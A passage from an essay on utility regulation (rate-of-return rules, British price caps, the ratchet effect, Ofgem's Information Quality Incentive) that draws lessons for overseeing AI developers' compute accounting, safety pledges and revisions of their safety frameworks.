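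In a reply of the same title, Cicala (2021) argued that long-term contracts had tied these plants to high prices and that they obtained market rates only after deregulation. Across the industry, the prices plants paid for fuel fell one-for-one with what they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. Han and colleagues also mention early results suggesting that plants with bad contracts did negotiate better terms. The average effect remains in doubt, but the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Most utilities seem to have paid reasonable prices for coal, while a few put up with terrible contracts for years because customers were paying. A regulator with a small audit staff would do best to audit those few.

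Rode and Fischbeck studied the returns on capital that regulators approved in 1,596 electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2018. The approved return on equity, the shareholders' part of the capital, averaged 5.1 percentage points more than the return on safe government debt, and the difference grew over time. Shareholders need some reward for risk, but Rode and Fischbeck could not explain the growth with the standard financial model that regulators say they use.

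Dunkle Werner and Jarvis added gas utilities and extended the data to 2022. In their central estimate, approved returns were generally 2 to 5 percentage points above what shareholders needed. With assumptions more favourable to the utilities, the gap was 0.5 to 2 points. Comparing each utility with itself from one rate case to the next, they found that an extra point of return was associated with 3–4% more capital and no significant change in operating costs. In the published version, *Rate of return regulation revisited*, the increase in capital is 2–4%.

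This supports the broad idea that utilities favour spending that earns them a return. It fits less well with the original model, in which a higher allowed return leads to less capital. A plausible explanation is that a utility has to plan, finance and defend every project, and a bigger margin makes more projects worth the effort. Causation could also run the other way, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis acknowledge. A regulator that wants more investment, perhaps for local jobs, may approve a higher return to get it.

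They estimate that excess returns cost American customers an average of about $7 billion a year over three decades, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of this came from overpaying for plant the utilities would have owned anyway, rather than from extra plant. The average electric utility in their data had $2.4 billion of capital, a little under half of it from shareholders, so one extra percentage point of return on equity costs its customers about $11 million a year even if it builds nothing more. Anyone who pays for an input should therefore worry at least as much about the price as about the effect on what the firm buys.

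Utilities' preference for owning capital also shows when customers offer to provide it. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* describes large customers who offered to pay for their own grid connections, or even to build the equipment and hand it over. Many utilities fought these offers, some in court. A utility earns no return on equipment it got for free, so it has a reason to refuse even when accepting would keep its costs down.

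### Padding and shifting costs

A utility can also profit from operating costs if it times them well. American regulators usually base prices on costs in a *test year*, a single twelve-month period, and those prices last until the next rate case. Suppose a company moves $5 million of one-off repairs into the test year, and its next rate case comes three years later. Its prices then include $5 million for those repairs each year, so it collects $15 million for work that cost $5 million.

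Cost shifting is harder to catch because, as Joskow notes, dividing joint costs between products is partly arbitrary even when the audit is accurate. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a head office that serves both a regulated network and a competitive business. If it raises the network's share from 50% to 80%, the network's customers pay $3 million more, and the competitive business can undercut rivals that have to pay for their own offices. Jamasb and colleagues found that some electricity regulators had seen companies move costs in this direction. Averch and Johnson showed that a company with a capped rate of return may even expand into a second regulated market at a loss, and may drive out rivals with lower costs, because the capital it uses there counts towards the total on which it may earn a return.

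Costs can also shift from one group of customers to another. Utilities normally charge a new customer a rate based on average costs, many of which date from when equipment was cheaper. Wires and cables cost 152% more in 2026 than at the start of 2019, according to American Affairs. A data centre that pays the average rate therefore leaves other customers with part of the bill for expanding the grid. In March 2026 seven large AI companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for all the new grid equipment that their data centres require. As with the head-office problem, somebody will have to decide which upgrades to the shared network a data centre requires.

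### How regulators responded

Regulators' most direct defence is the *prudence review*, in which they refuse to let a utility recover costs that a sensible manager would not have incurred. This deters obvious waste but works poorly where the utility knows much more than the reviewer, as with coal contracts. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* also gives theoretical grounds for thinking that refusing capital costs will sometimes increase overinvestment. This fits the Averch-Johnson model, in which a lower s leads to more capital, because a utility that expects to lose part of its investment faces something like a lower s.

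The delay between rate cases acts as an accidental price cap, which gives the utility a reason to save. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many regulators let utilities pass changes in fuel costs straight on to customers, which removed much of this incentive for fuel. For other costs, the incentive is weaker because the utility usually decides when to ask for a new case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the gap between approved returns and government bond yields was 0.14 points wider for each additional year between cases. Utilities waited longer when their returns were generous. A few regulators, including Vermont's, now adjust the return automatically when bond yields change, so utilities gain less from choosing the timing.

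Uniform accounts, audits and a legal right to see the company's books make it harder to hide a cost under the wrong heading and easier to compare companies. But somebody still has to divide up the joint costs.

In the 2010s, British regulators addressed the capital bias directly by regulating total expenditure, or *totex*. The regulator decides in advance what fraction of all spending will count as capital, whatever the company buys. If the fraction is 70%, a company might meet a need by spending £10 million on either a new transformer or contracts that pay customers to use less power. In both cases, £7 million goes into the capital base and earns a return, and customers repay the other £3 million straight away. With the 2.5-point margin from the earlier example, both options add £175,000 to the first year's profit. Under the old rules, the transformer would have added £250,000 and the contracts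 nothing.

Totex removes the reason to prefer capital and most of the reason to relabel operating costs as capital. But if s is still above r, the company gains a little from every kind of spending. British regulators counter this by fixing an allowance for total spending and making the company bear part of any excess. They then have to know how large the allowance should be, so the company's private information about its costs matters as much as before.

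### Pledges and required documents

Rules for AI developers can also be based on inputs, such as the money, staff or computing power a developer devotes to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team less than a year later. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share.

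Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have committed less than it seemed to, because the 20% applied to the computing power the company had in mid-2023. If a developer's computing power then grows tenfold, 20% of the original stock is 2% of the new total.

A developer can also count more of its work as safety. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and uses 8 to test for dangerous abilities and monitor its models. It uses another 12 to train its models to follow instructions, which its customers want anyway. If it calls both activities safety, it can report that 20% of its computing power goes to safety without changing anything it does. This is a form of cost shifting. As with the head office, there may be no correct way to divide the work, since the same training can make a model both safer and more useful.

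Unlike a utility, a developer earns no regulated return on safety work, so a pledge will seldom lead it to spend too much. It will look for the cheapest work that counts toward the pledge. If only computing power counts, it will run large automated tests even where a few more skilled researchers would find more problems. A designer can borrow the idea behind totex and give equal credit for each dollar, whether it is spent on computing, staff or outside testers.

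A rule that links profit to spending on an input risks encouraging overspending. Cicala gives the example of American health insurers, which must refund customers if they spend too small a share of their revenue on medical care. If the required share is 80%, an insurer with $80 million of medical costs can collect $100 million and keep $20 million for overheads and profit. If medical costs rise to $88 million, it can collect $110 million and keep $22 million. The rule stops insurers from spending very little on care, but it also gives them a reason to accept higher medical bills. A subsidy that paid AI developers $1.10 for each dollar they spent on safety computing would also give them a reason to overspend.

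Required documents are also inputs. A developer can meet a duty to publish a safety framework by hiring good writers, and an overseer can learn little from the framework's length or polish about how carefully anyone tested the model. Documents are more useful when every developer has to report the same items in the same form, because an overseer can then compare them and notice what is missing. Uniform accounts made this possible for utilities. California and New York prescribe the topics a framework must cover but let each developer choose the measures.

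### Counting computing power and cost

A developer close to a legal threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ computing operations, has a reason to count as little of its computing as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) explains how it could do so.

The main example is DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose low reported cost came up in the debate about monopoly. DeepSeek used *distillation*, training V3 partly on the outputs of a more powerful model, R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. The omission need not have been deliberate deception, since no law required DeepSeek to count R1. A law that defined cost as narrowly would encourage other developers to move as much work as they could into stages it did not count.

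Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for its final training run, 5 × 10²⁵ to train a teacher model, and 3 × 10²⁵ on versions that it discards. The final run alone is below California's threshold, but the whole project, at 1.4 × 10²⁶, is above it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only the end-to-end training and leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit much of their work, and propose counting everything the developer spends on the project, including data preparation and discarded versions.

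Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, because their cost is often impossible to trace and everybody has access to them anyway. This opens another loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. They suggest closing it by still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Companies working together under a contract would count as one developer, so they could not split a project between them.

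Separate limits on cost and computing power also help, with the rules applying once a developer exceeds either one. Human-written data are expensive but use almost no computing power, while machine-generated data are cheap but use a lot of it. With only one limit, a developer could stay below it by switching from one kind of data to the other. Where developers buy outside services and cannot know exactly how much computing power was used, Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, as financial accountants do. The developer would have to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

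The most difficult proposal from Casper and colleagues is to exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing whether a model can help with weapons. Without this exemption, a developer near the limit could avoid regulation by testing less, but the exemption also gives the developer a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work, just as a spending pledge would. They would make the developer show that the work did not also improve the model's abilities. This burden of proof is sensible, but an auditor would need considerable technical skill to judge whether the developer had met it.

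They also recommend revising limits and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. No accounting rule can make a fixed number of operations represent the same danger for years. However, gaming the count matters less when it decides which developers are covered than when it sets a reward. A developer far above the limit gains nothing by hiding a tenth of its computing power, but if a scheme paid for each unit, every developer would gain from every unit it could reclassify.

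### When to use input rules

Input rules are best used to decide which developers to oversee. An overseer has to make that decision before the developers' models reach the public, and a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, while what the model does can only be measured later.

Inputs are also worth counting when results are too rare to judge, as with catastrophes. Even then, the rule should name something that an outsider can verify and that the developer can't easily use for another purpose. For example, it could require a developer to give independent testers a set amount of computing power and four weeks with each new model before release. The testers would know if they had received less. The developer could not meet this requirement by relabelling work it was already doing, though the tests might still be poor.

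An overseer can also repay safety costs. The developer in the earlier example would skip $20 million of testing because it would bear only $10 million of the harm the tests would avoid. If a public fund repaid the $20 million, the developer would no longer save money by skipping the tests. But it would have little reason to run them cheaply or well, so the fund would need to specify the tests and conduct a prudence review. The fund should repay no more than the actual cost, because any margin would give the developer the same reason to spend more that utilities have had.

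## Setting a fixed target and revising it

Once a regulator stops repaying a firm's costs, it has to set a target for the firm and eventually revise it. British regulators have been doing this with price caps since 1984. Companies have profited from the revisions, mainly by choosing when to save money, when to invest and how far to let service quality fall.

### The British price cap

In the early 1980s the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom, which would face little competition for years. Some officials wanted to limit the company's rate of return, as American regulators did. The government asked Stephen Littlechild to compare the options, and his 1983 report recommended a five-year cap on the prices of the services with the least competition. The government set the first cap at RPI − 3, and used the same kind of formula for gas, water and electricity as it sold those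 industries too:

p₁ = p₀(1 + RPI − x)

Suppose a network collects £200 million this year and spends £180 million. Inflation is 4% and x is 3%, so if it sells the same amount next year, the regulator lets it collect 1% more, or £202 million. If managers do nothing and costs rise with inflation, the network spends £187.2 million and its profit falls from £20 million to £14.8 million. If they find savings of 3%, profit stays roughly level at £20.4 million. If they find savings of 5%, it rises to £24.2 million. Customers benefit from a 3% improvement whether or not the company achieves it, and the company keeps any savings beyond that.

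For energy networks, Ofgem first decides what costs it will allow over the next five years, then picks p₀ and x so that expected revenue covers the total. Many combinations would do this, and Joskow describes the choice as a matter of judgement. In its 2004 review, Ofgem set x at zero for almost every local electricity company and built the savings it expected into the starting prices. In June it proposed cutting those prices by an average of 2.5%. By November, after consulting the companies and others, it had settled on an average rise of 1.3%. For United Utilities, a proposed cut of 1.8% became a rise of 8%. The companies may well have produced good evidence in those five months, but changes of this size also show how much a company can gain by arguing with the regulator.

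### Waiting for the reset

Suppose a company under a five-year cap can reorganise its depots at a one-off cost of £25 million and save £10 million a year from then on. The regulator will base the next cap on the company's costs in year 5, so customers receive the saving from year 6.

A company that reorganises at the start of year 1 keeps the saving for five years, so it collects £50 million and makes £25 million after paying for the reorganisation. If it reorganises at the start of year 4, it keeps the saving for only two years, collects £20 million and loses £5 million. It does better to wait until year 6, when a new five-year cap begins. Customers then get lower prices from year 11 instead of year 6, which costs them £50 million.

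The company also has a reason to spend more in year 5. Under rate-of-return regulation, a utility can profit by moving repairs into the test year. Moving them into year 5 has the same effect here, and the gain lasts for the whole of the next cap. Even waste can be profitable, because spending an unnecessary £1 million in year 5 reduces that year's profit by £1 million but, if the regulator doesn't notice, raises revenue by £1 million in each of the next five years.

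According to Joskow, Ofgem saw that companies in Britain appeared to cut costs hardest early in each period between reviews and to ease off as the next review approached.

Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied Chile's electricity distributors, whose prices the regulator reviews every four years. Costs as a share of revenue fell after Chile introduced price caps. Within each cycle from 1989, however, they fell sharply at first and rose again around the review.

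A ratio of costs to revenue can also rise because revenue has dropped, so Di Tella and Dyck looked at share prices as well. They compared how each company's shares moved around its quarterly announcements with how they would normally be expected to move. Shares usually did badly when a company reported unexpectedly high costs, but they did better if the report came during a review. Investors would welcome bad news about costs only if they expected it to bring higher prices later, which makes innocent explanations harder to believe. The effect shrank over time, perhaps because investors came to expect companies to pad their costs.

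Ofgem responded with a *rolling carry-over*, which lets a company keep each saving for five years regardless of when it makes it. The table shows how this changes the depot example.

| Reorganises at the start of | Profit if the saving ends at the reset (£m) | Profit with carry-over (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 25 |
| Year 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Year 4 | −5 | 25 |
| Year 5 | −15 | 25 |

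With the carry-over, the company gains nothing by delaying a saving. If it also has to bear each overspend for five years, it gains much less from loading costs into year 5. Customers wait longer for savings made late in a period, so they would receive a year-4 saving in year 9. Without the carry-over, though, the company would probably have put the job off, and customers would have waited until year 11.

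The mechanism needs reliable accounts for every year, because the regulator has to know when each saving began. In 2004 Ofgem adopted a carry-over formula for capital spending. Companies' accounts were not yet consistent enough to use a formula for operating costs, so Ofgem only promised that companies could keep those savings for five years, and it began work on better accounts.

### Collecting money for work and postponing it

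Price caps on networks include money for investment that has not happened yet. Suppose Ofgem allows £100 million for replacing old transformers, with a return of 7% a year and depreciation over 20 years. Over five years the company collects about £56 million. If it never replaces the transformers, it keeps that money, and at the next review it can ask for the £100 million again on the grounds that the transformers are now very old.

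Regulators find this hard to police because a company can underspend for other reasons. It may have found a better way of doing things, its engineers may have discovered that the transformers would last another ten years, or demand may have grown more slowly than expected. The company knows the reason, but the regulator sees only that it spent less than forecast. Statistical comparisons help less here than with operating costs, since investment needs depend on the age and layout of each network. In 2004 companies asked Ofgem for investment budgets that averaged over 50% more than it had approved for the previous five years. Some of the increase was needed because much of the equipment dated from the 1950s and 1960s.

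Ofgem therefore reserved the right to *claw back* capital savings that clearly came from cutting service rather than efficiency. Joskow observes that this sounds like an American prudence review, which price caps were supposed to replace. Clawback also weakens the incentive to save. A company that expects to lose half of its unspent budget in a dispute with the regulator has less reason to look for a cheaper method, and it may spend the money on something unnecessary to avoid the dispute. A narrower rule works better where the regulator can list the work in advance. If the company was paid to replace 200 transformers and replaced 120, the regulator can take back the money for the other 80 without judging anyone's motives.

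### Letting service slip

A company can cut this year's costs by trimming fewer trees near its power lines. Customers may not notice until a storm a year or two later. By then the company has kept the saving, and it can use the poor service record to ask for more money at the next review.

Despite fears that reliability would decline, the number and length of power cuts in Britain both fell after 1990, which Joskow attributes partly to the quality standards that accompanied the caps. By contrast, *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reported that reliability in Ontario had declined after ten years of incentive regulation.

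Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) tried to isolate the effect of the standards by comparing American utilities with and without quality regulation. *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, by Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, cites the study as evidence that standards allow companies to save money without harming service. The study also found that maintenance spending affects how long customers go without power, which fits the story about the trees.

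A smaller study, Malla's *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. It used data on 62 American utilities from 1998 to 2011. Customers lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year where a utility faced quality standards and 144 minutes where it did not, a difference of 25%. Most of that gap came from other differences between the utilities. After allowing for factors such as customer density and the share of cables underground, Malla attributed a reduction of slightly less than 4% to the standards, and found no clear effect on how often the power failed.

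Results from Latin America are far larger. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) studied 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average length of power cuts per customer fell by 40% and their frequency by 45%. Service in many developing countries had been very poor, so companies had more room to improve. Regulators may also have acted when service was unusually bad and likely to recover anyway. The evidence supports adding quality standards to a cap, but a regulator with a reasonably reliable network should not expect a 40% improvement.

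Standards also create thresholds that companies can exploit. Until 2007 Italy based its rewards and penalties on the length of power cuts lasting more than three minutes. A company could therefore do well by restoring power in under three minutes, even if the power failed again soon afterwards. From 2008 the regulator also counted the number of cuts, including short ones.

### The ratchet effect

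All these games depend on the firm knowing that the regulator will use its current results to set its next target. The flat water company from the earlier example shows why this can lead a firm to make no savings at all. The company spends £100 million a year, or £80 million if its managers do both money-saving jobs. Doing both takes effort that the managers value at £5.5 million a year. Suppose the regulator sets the price at £100 million for one year and then resets it.

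If the company does both jobs in the first year, it makes a profit of £20 million. The managers count the trouble of doing the jobs as £5.5 million, so the profit is worth £14.5 million to them. The regulator then sees that the company has low costs and sets the second year's price at £80 million. The managers have to do both jobs again just for the company to break even, which leaves them £5.5 million worse off that year. Over the two years they come out £9 million ahead.

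If the managers do neither job in the first year, the company wastes £20 million but still breaks even, and it looks like a well-run hilly company. The regulator therefore leaves the price at £100 million. In the second year the managers do both jobs and end up £14.5 million ahead, which is more than they would have gained without the first year's waste.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. They knew it from Soviet factories, where managers who beat the plan one year received a harder plan the next. A regulator could remove the effect by promising never to reset the price, but customers would then never benefit from the utility's savings.

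### A promise that is hard to keep

A regulator could compromise by promising not to tighten the target for a set number of years. Companies have good reason to doubt such a promise. Once a company has found its savings, the regulator can cut prices immediately without losing those savings, and customers will be complaining about the company's profits. The officials who made the promise may also have left. Joskow notes that, under one reading of US law, a regulatory commission cannot bind its successors.

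Littlechild's own time as Britain's electricity regulator shows how this can happen. The first price caps on local networks had been generous, averaging RPI + 2.5%. In August 1994 he announced tighter caps to run for five years from April 1995. In December the conglomerate Trafalgar House tried to buy one of the companies, Northern Electric, whose managers resisted by promising shareholders very large payouts. These promises revealed how much money the new caps would leave in the industry. In March 1995, before the caps had taken effect, Littlechild said he would reconsider them. In July he tightened them, raising x from 2% to 3% and adding another large one-off price cut.

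Companies still cut costs after the broken promise. Domah and Pollitt (2001), which Joskow calls the most comprehensive study of these companies, found that the costs under managers' control rose in the early 1990s and fell dramatically after 1995. Customers benefited from the broken promise, at least in the short run. The larger danger is to investment, because a company may choose cheap, short-lived equipment if it expects the regulator to cut prices as soon as the company has sunk money into a network. This is the opposite of the Averch-Johnson effect.

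A longer interval between resets gives the company more time to profit from its savings but also prolongs any mistake in the target. Ofgem tried an eight-year period for local electricity networks from 2015 and went back to five years in 2023. American plans typically run for three to five years, according to Joskow.

Many schemes include *reopeners*, which let the regulator or the company revisit the target early if an event specified in advance occurs, such as a change in the law. This makes the promise to keep the target fixed easier to believe, because the regulator has said when it will make exceptions. Companies usually learn that their costs have changed before the regulator does. They will ask for a reopener when costs have risen and say nothing when costs have fallen, so the regulator needs its own right to trigger one.

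### Developers that revise their own thresholds

Safety frameworks for AI models also set targets. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and lists the precautions a developer must have in place before releasing a model with that ability. Developers have to revise these targets because tests that once distinguished between models become easy for all of them, new dangers appear, and some precautions turn out not to work.

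A utility worries that its regulator will make its target harder, whereas frontier developers can usually make their own targets easier. The ratchet effect still gives developers a reason to hold back. If a developer shows that it can protect its models from a foreign intelligence service, overseers may require that level of protection from then on.

The other games also have counterparts in AI development. A developer can hurry a release before a stricter version of its framework takes effect. It can promise a safeguard for its next model, then release that model under a new framework that postpones the safeguard to the following model. It can also run every test on its list but give the testers three days instead of three weeks.

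Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which committed it to pause training or delay a release if its models became dangerous faster than its precautions improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which the company used its third level of precautions. About a week before the release, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by some insiders who already had access to its systems. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own whenever its precautions fell behind. It promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals instead, and argued that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on.

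OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities that the framework tracks and said it would address that risk through other policies, such as its rules for users.

Each change had a respectable argument behind it. Protecting a model from trusted employees is very hard, and a company may reasonably decide that persuasion needs a different kind of rule. But each change also removed a duty from the company that made it. The May 2025 change is the most troubling because Anthropic made it when the old wording was about to apply to a finished product.

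### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the American public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

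There is a good case for using expectations, because by the time a speed-up is clear in the data, the models causing it already exist and the company may have little time to prepare. British price reviews use forecasts for a similar reason, since next year's investment has to be paid for before anyone can measure it. Anthropic also accepted the threshold earlier than if it had waited for proof, whereas a company that games its targets usually wants the harder ones to come later.

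The statement is weak evidence of how the company would behave if a declaration were against its interests. Anthropic was nine days from going public. Rapid progress attracts investors, and companies can be penalized under securities law for leaving out a risk they know about, so Anthropic had reasons unrelated to safety to make the statement. Outsiders also can't easily check an expectation. The independent evaluator METR had estimated a few days earlier that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that estimate covered only the recent past. If Anthropic had said that it did not expect a dramatic speed-up, no outsider could have proved it wrong at the time.

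An overseer could make such statements easier to check by requiring a number and a date. For example, a developer might forecast that by the end of 2027, a given amount of progress will take six months instead of twelve. The overseer could then compare the forecast with what happened. It should also require forecasts from developers that say they have *not* met the threshold, because those developers have a stronger reason to skew their forecasts.

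### Telling learning from gaming

A revision of the target reflects learning if the developer would have made it even without a model to release. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done, but an overseer can set rules in advance that prevent a revision from making it easier to release the model that prompted it.

Under the simplest such rule, changes that tighten a developer's framework take effect at once, but changes that loosen it apply only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes the new version. Anthropic would then have had to meet the older security standard for Claude Opus 4 or hold the model back. It could still have adopted the narrower standard for later models, and critics could have argued about that standard on its merits.

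Changes of test need a separate rule, because a developer can loosen a threshold by switching to a harder test and keeping the same number. Suppose a framework requires extra precautions once a model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of weapons knowledge. A new model scores 55. The developer says the test is out of date and replaces it with a harder one, on which the model scores 30, but keeps the threshold at 50. To check whether the two thresholds are equivalent, the overseer could have the developer run its older models on both tests. If models that score about 50 on the old test score about 27 on the new one, the new threshold should be 27, and the new model has crossed it. The developer might have a good reason for a higher number, for instance that the answers to the old test had leaked into its training data. But it would have to provide evidence of this, which an outside evaluator could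 check.

Some revisions can follow a schedule. Italy's electricity regulator gives each district a target for power cuts that tightens every year, reaching a national standard over the 12 years from 2004. Cambini and colleagues explain that districts that start with worse service have to improve faster. Since a district's later results don't change its path, a company that improves early doesn't get a harder target as a result. An overseer could likewise set dates for stricter requirements on security against theft, where the necessary steps are fairly well known. A schedule would work less well for dangerous abilities, because nobody knows in advance which ones will appear. For those, a framework needs reopeners with named triggers, such as a serious incident at any developer or a test on which two models in a row score above 90%.

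A developer's past revisions also help distinguish learning from gaming. A developer that is learning in good faith should sometimes find that a rule was too lax and sometimes that it was too strict. If it instead loosens a rule that is about to constrain it five times in a row, gaming is the likelier explanation. This pattern isn't proof, since a cautious first draft could have been too strict throughout.

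Rules like these make commitments harder to loosen, which gives developers another reason to promise little. Utility regulators would recognise this problem. An overseer can reduce it by setting a minimum that every framework must include, so that developers cannot avoid the rules by promising nothing. It can also let developers label some commitments as trials that expire after a year unless renewed. A developer could then try an ambitious precaution without committing to it permanently, and the public would know from the start which promises were temporary.

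An overseer can adapt the carry-over too. If standards are reset often and a developer benefits from beating one only until the next reset, it will have little reason to try. An overseer that gives faster review to developers that exceed its security standard could guarantee this treatment for a developer's next three releases, even if it raises the standard for everyone in the meantime. The developer would then lose nothing by showing early what it can do.

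## Getting an honest baseline from forecasts and comparisons

To set a target for the next five years, a regulator needs to know what the firm will have to spend. The firm can usually make the best forecast, but it also gains from making a high one. If a network expects to spend £100 million and persuades the regulator to allow £110 million, it can keep the extra £10 million under a fixed price without cutting its costs. Some regulators offer contracts under which exaggeration costs the firm money. Others compare firms with one another to depend less on any one firm's figures.

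### A menu for two water companies

The simplest menu that Joskow describes offers a company two options, a fixed price or full repayment of its costs. The regulator can set a much lower fixed price than it could without the second option, because a company that can't cover its costs at that price will choose repayment instead.

A better menu replaces full repayment with a weak form of sharing. Take the flat and hilly water companies again, which spend £100 million and £120 million before any savings. As before, overhauling the pumps saves £18 million for £4 million of managers' trouble, and renegotiating supply contracts saves £2 million for £1.5 million. The regulator offers both companies the same choice:

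- a fixed price of £87 million, with the company keeping everything it saves (b = 1)
- £25.5 million plus 75% of whatever the company spends, so that it keeps a quarter of each saving (b = 0.25)

| Company | Contract | Jobs done | Cost (£m) | Revenue (£m) | Profit (£m) | Profit less managers' trouble (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Fixed price | Both | 80 | 87 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Flat | Sharing | Pumps | 82 | 87 | 5 | 1 |
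| Hilly | Fixed price | Both | 100 | 87 | −13 | −18.5 |
| Hilly | Sharing | Pumps | 102 | 102 | 0 | −4 |

The flat company does best with the fixed price and the hilly company with sharing, so each reveals its type by choosing in its own interest. Customers of the two companies pay £189 million, down from £194 million when both companies kept half of each saving. That improvement comes entirely from the lower sharing rate, since customers would also pay £189 million if the regulator offered only the 25% contract. But the menu also leads the flat company to rework its supply contracts, which it would leave unchanged if the 25% contract were the only option.

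The regulator can't take away all of the flat company's profit. If it lowered the fixed price below £86.5 million, the flat company would do better by posing as hilly. At £86.5 million the company makes £6.5 million, of which £5.5 million compensates the managers for the effort of doing the two jobs. The other £1 million is what they could get by taking the hilly company's contract. Economists call this £1 million an *information rent*, the profit a regulator must leave a low-cost firm so that it doesn't pretend to have high costs.

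The regulator could remove the rent by offering to repay costs in full instead of sharing them. The flat company would then gain nothing by claiming to be hilly, and the fixed price could fall to £85.5 million. But the hilly company would stop overhauling its pumps and spend £120 million, so customers would pay £205.5 million in total. Laffont and Tirole showed that the same trade-off holds with many types of firm. The lowest-cost firm gets the strongest incentive and the most profit, while the highest-cost firm gets the weakest incentive and no excess profit.

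To write such a menu, the regulator must know roughly how much costs can differ between firms and how much firms can save. It must also avoid using a firm's choice against it later. Otherwise the ratchet effect returns, because a flat company may choose the hilly company's contract if it expects that choosing the fixed price will lead to a tougher price next time.

### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

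Ofgem introduced a menu of this kind in its 2004 review of local electricity networks, after the companies asked for much larger investment budgets than its engineering consultants, PB Power, thought necessary. A company could accept a budget close to the consultants' figure and keep a large share of any saving, or take a bigger budget and keep a smaller share. Joskow calls this the most direct and extensive use of Laffont and Tirole's menu that he has seen. Ofgem's menu became known as the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), and Ofgem applied it to almost all of these networks' spending in the price control that began in 2015.

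Each company submitted a forecast, and Ofgem compared it with its own estimate of efficient spending. A company that forecast 10% more than Ofgem's estimate had a score of 110. The score affected the company's income in three ways:

- The company's allowance was a weighted average, with 75% of the weight on Ofgem's estimate and 25% on the company's forecast.
- A lower score gave the company a higher sharing rate.
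- A low score earned an upfront payment and a high score an upfront penalty.

The table gives some values from the 2015 scheme, as they appear in the CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015). All values except the sharing rate are in millions of pounds per £100 million of Ofgem's estimate. The best result in each of the last four rows is in bold.

| | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
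|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rate | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 |
| Upfront payment | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Total reward if the company spends 90 | **7.95** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Total reward if it spends 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Total reward if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 |
| Total reward if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** |

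A company does best by forecasting what it expects to spend. If it expects to spend £100 million but forecasts £120 million, its allowance rises by £5 million and it keeps half of that, or £2.5 million. But its upfront payment of £1.7 million becomes a penalty of £1.8 million, so it ends up £1 million worse off than with an honest forecast. If it forecasts £90 million, it gets a larger upfront payment, but its allowance is only £97.5 million and it has to bear 65% of the overspend. Without the upfront payments, the company would have done best with the highest forecast the CMA considered, £130 million.

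However, the reward for accuracy is small. A company that exaggerates by 10% loses only £0.2 million for each £100 million it spends. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, gives a similar example from gas distribution. A company that forecast £105 million and then spent £85 million would have earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than with an accurate forecast.

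### Why companies still had reason to exaggerate

Many people were suspicious of the rule that gave the company's forecast a 25% weight in its allowance. By itself the rule did little harm, because Ofgem had set the upfront payments to cancel out the gain from a higher forecast. Ofgem later showed that it could have produced the same rewards without the rule and avoided the confusion.

The bigger problem was that a company's forecast could influence Ofgem's estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend £100 million forecasts £105 million and convinces Ofgem that this is the efficient figure. Its score is then 100. It gets an allowance of £105 million, keeps 60% of the £5 million it doesn't spend, and receives about £1.8 million upfront, for a total of £4.8 million. An honest forecast would have earned it £1.7 million.

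Companies had opportunities to do this. In 2004 they discussed their plans with PB Power, and for the 2015 price control Ofgem based its estimate on the companies' own submissions. Shuttleworth (2008) defended the scheme in *IQI Reviewed*, written for the network owner EDF Energy, but agreed that PB Power's forecasts were not independent.

Companies also had to think about the next review. Under the 2015 values, each extra 1% on the baseline is worth about £0.6 million to a company that spends £100 million. A company that exaggerates by 10% therefore gains overall if doing so raises its next baseline by as little as half a percent.

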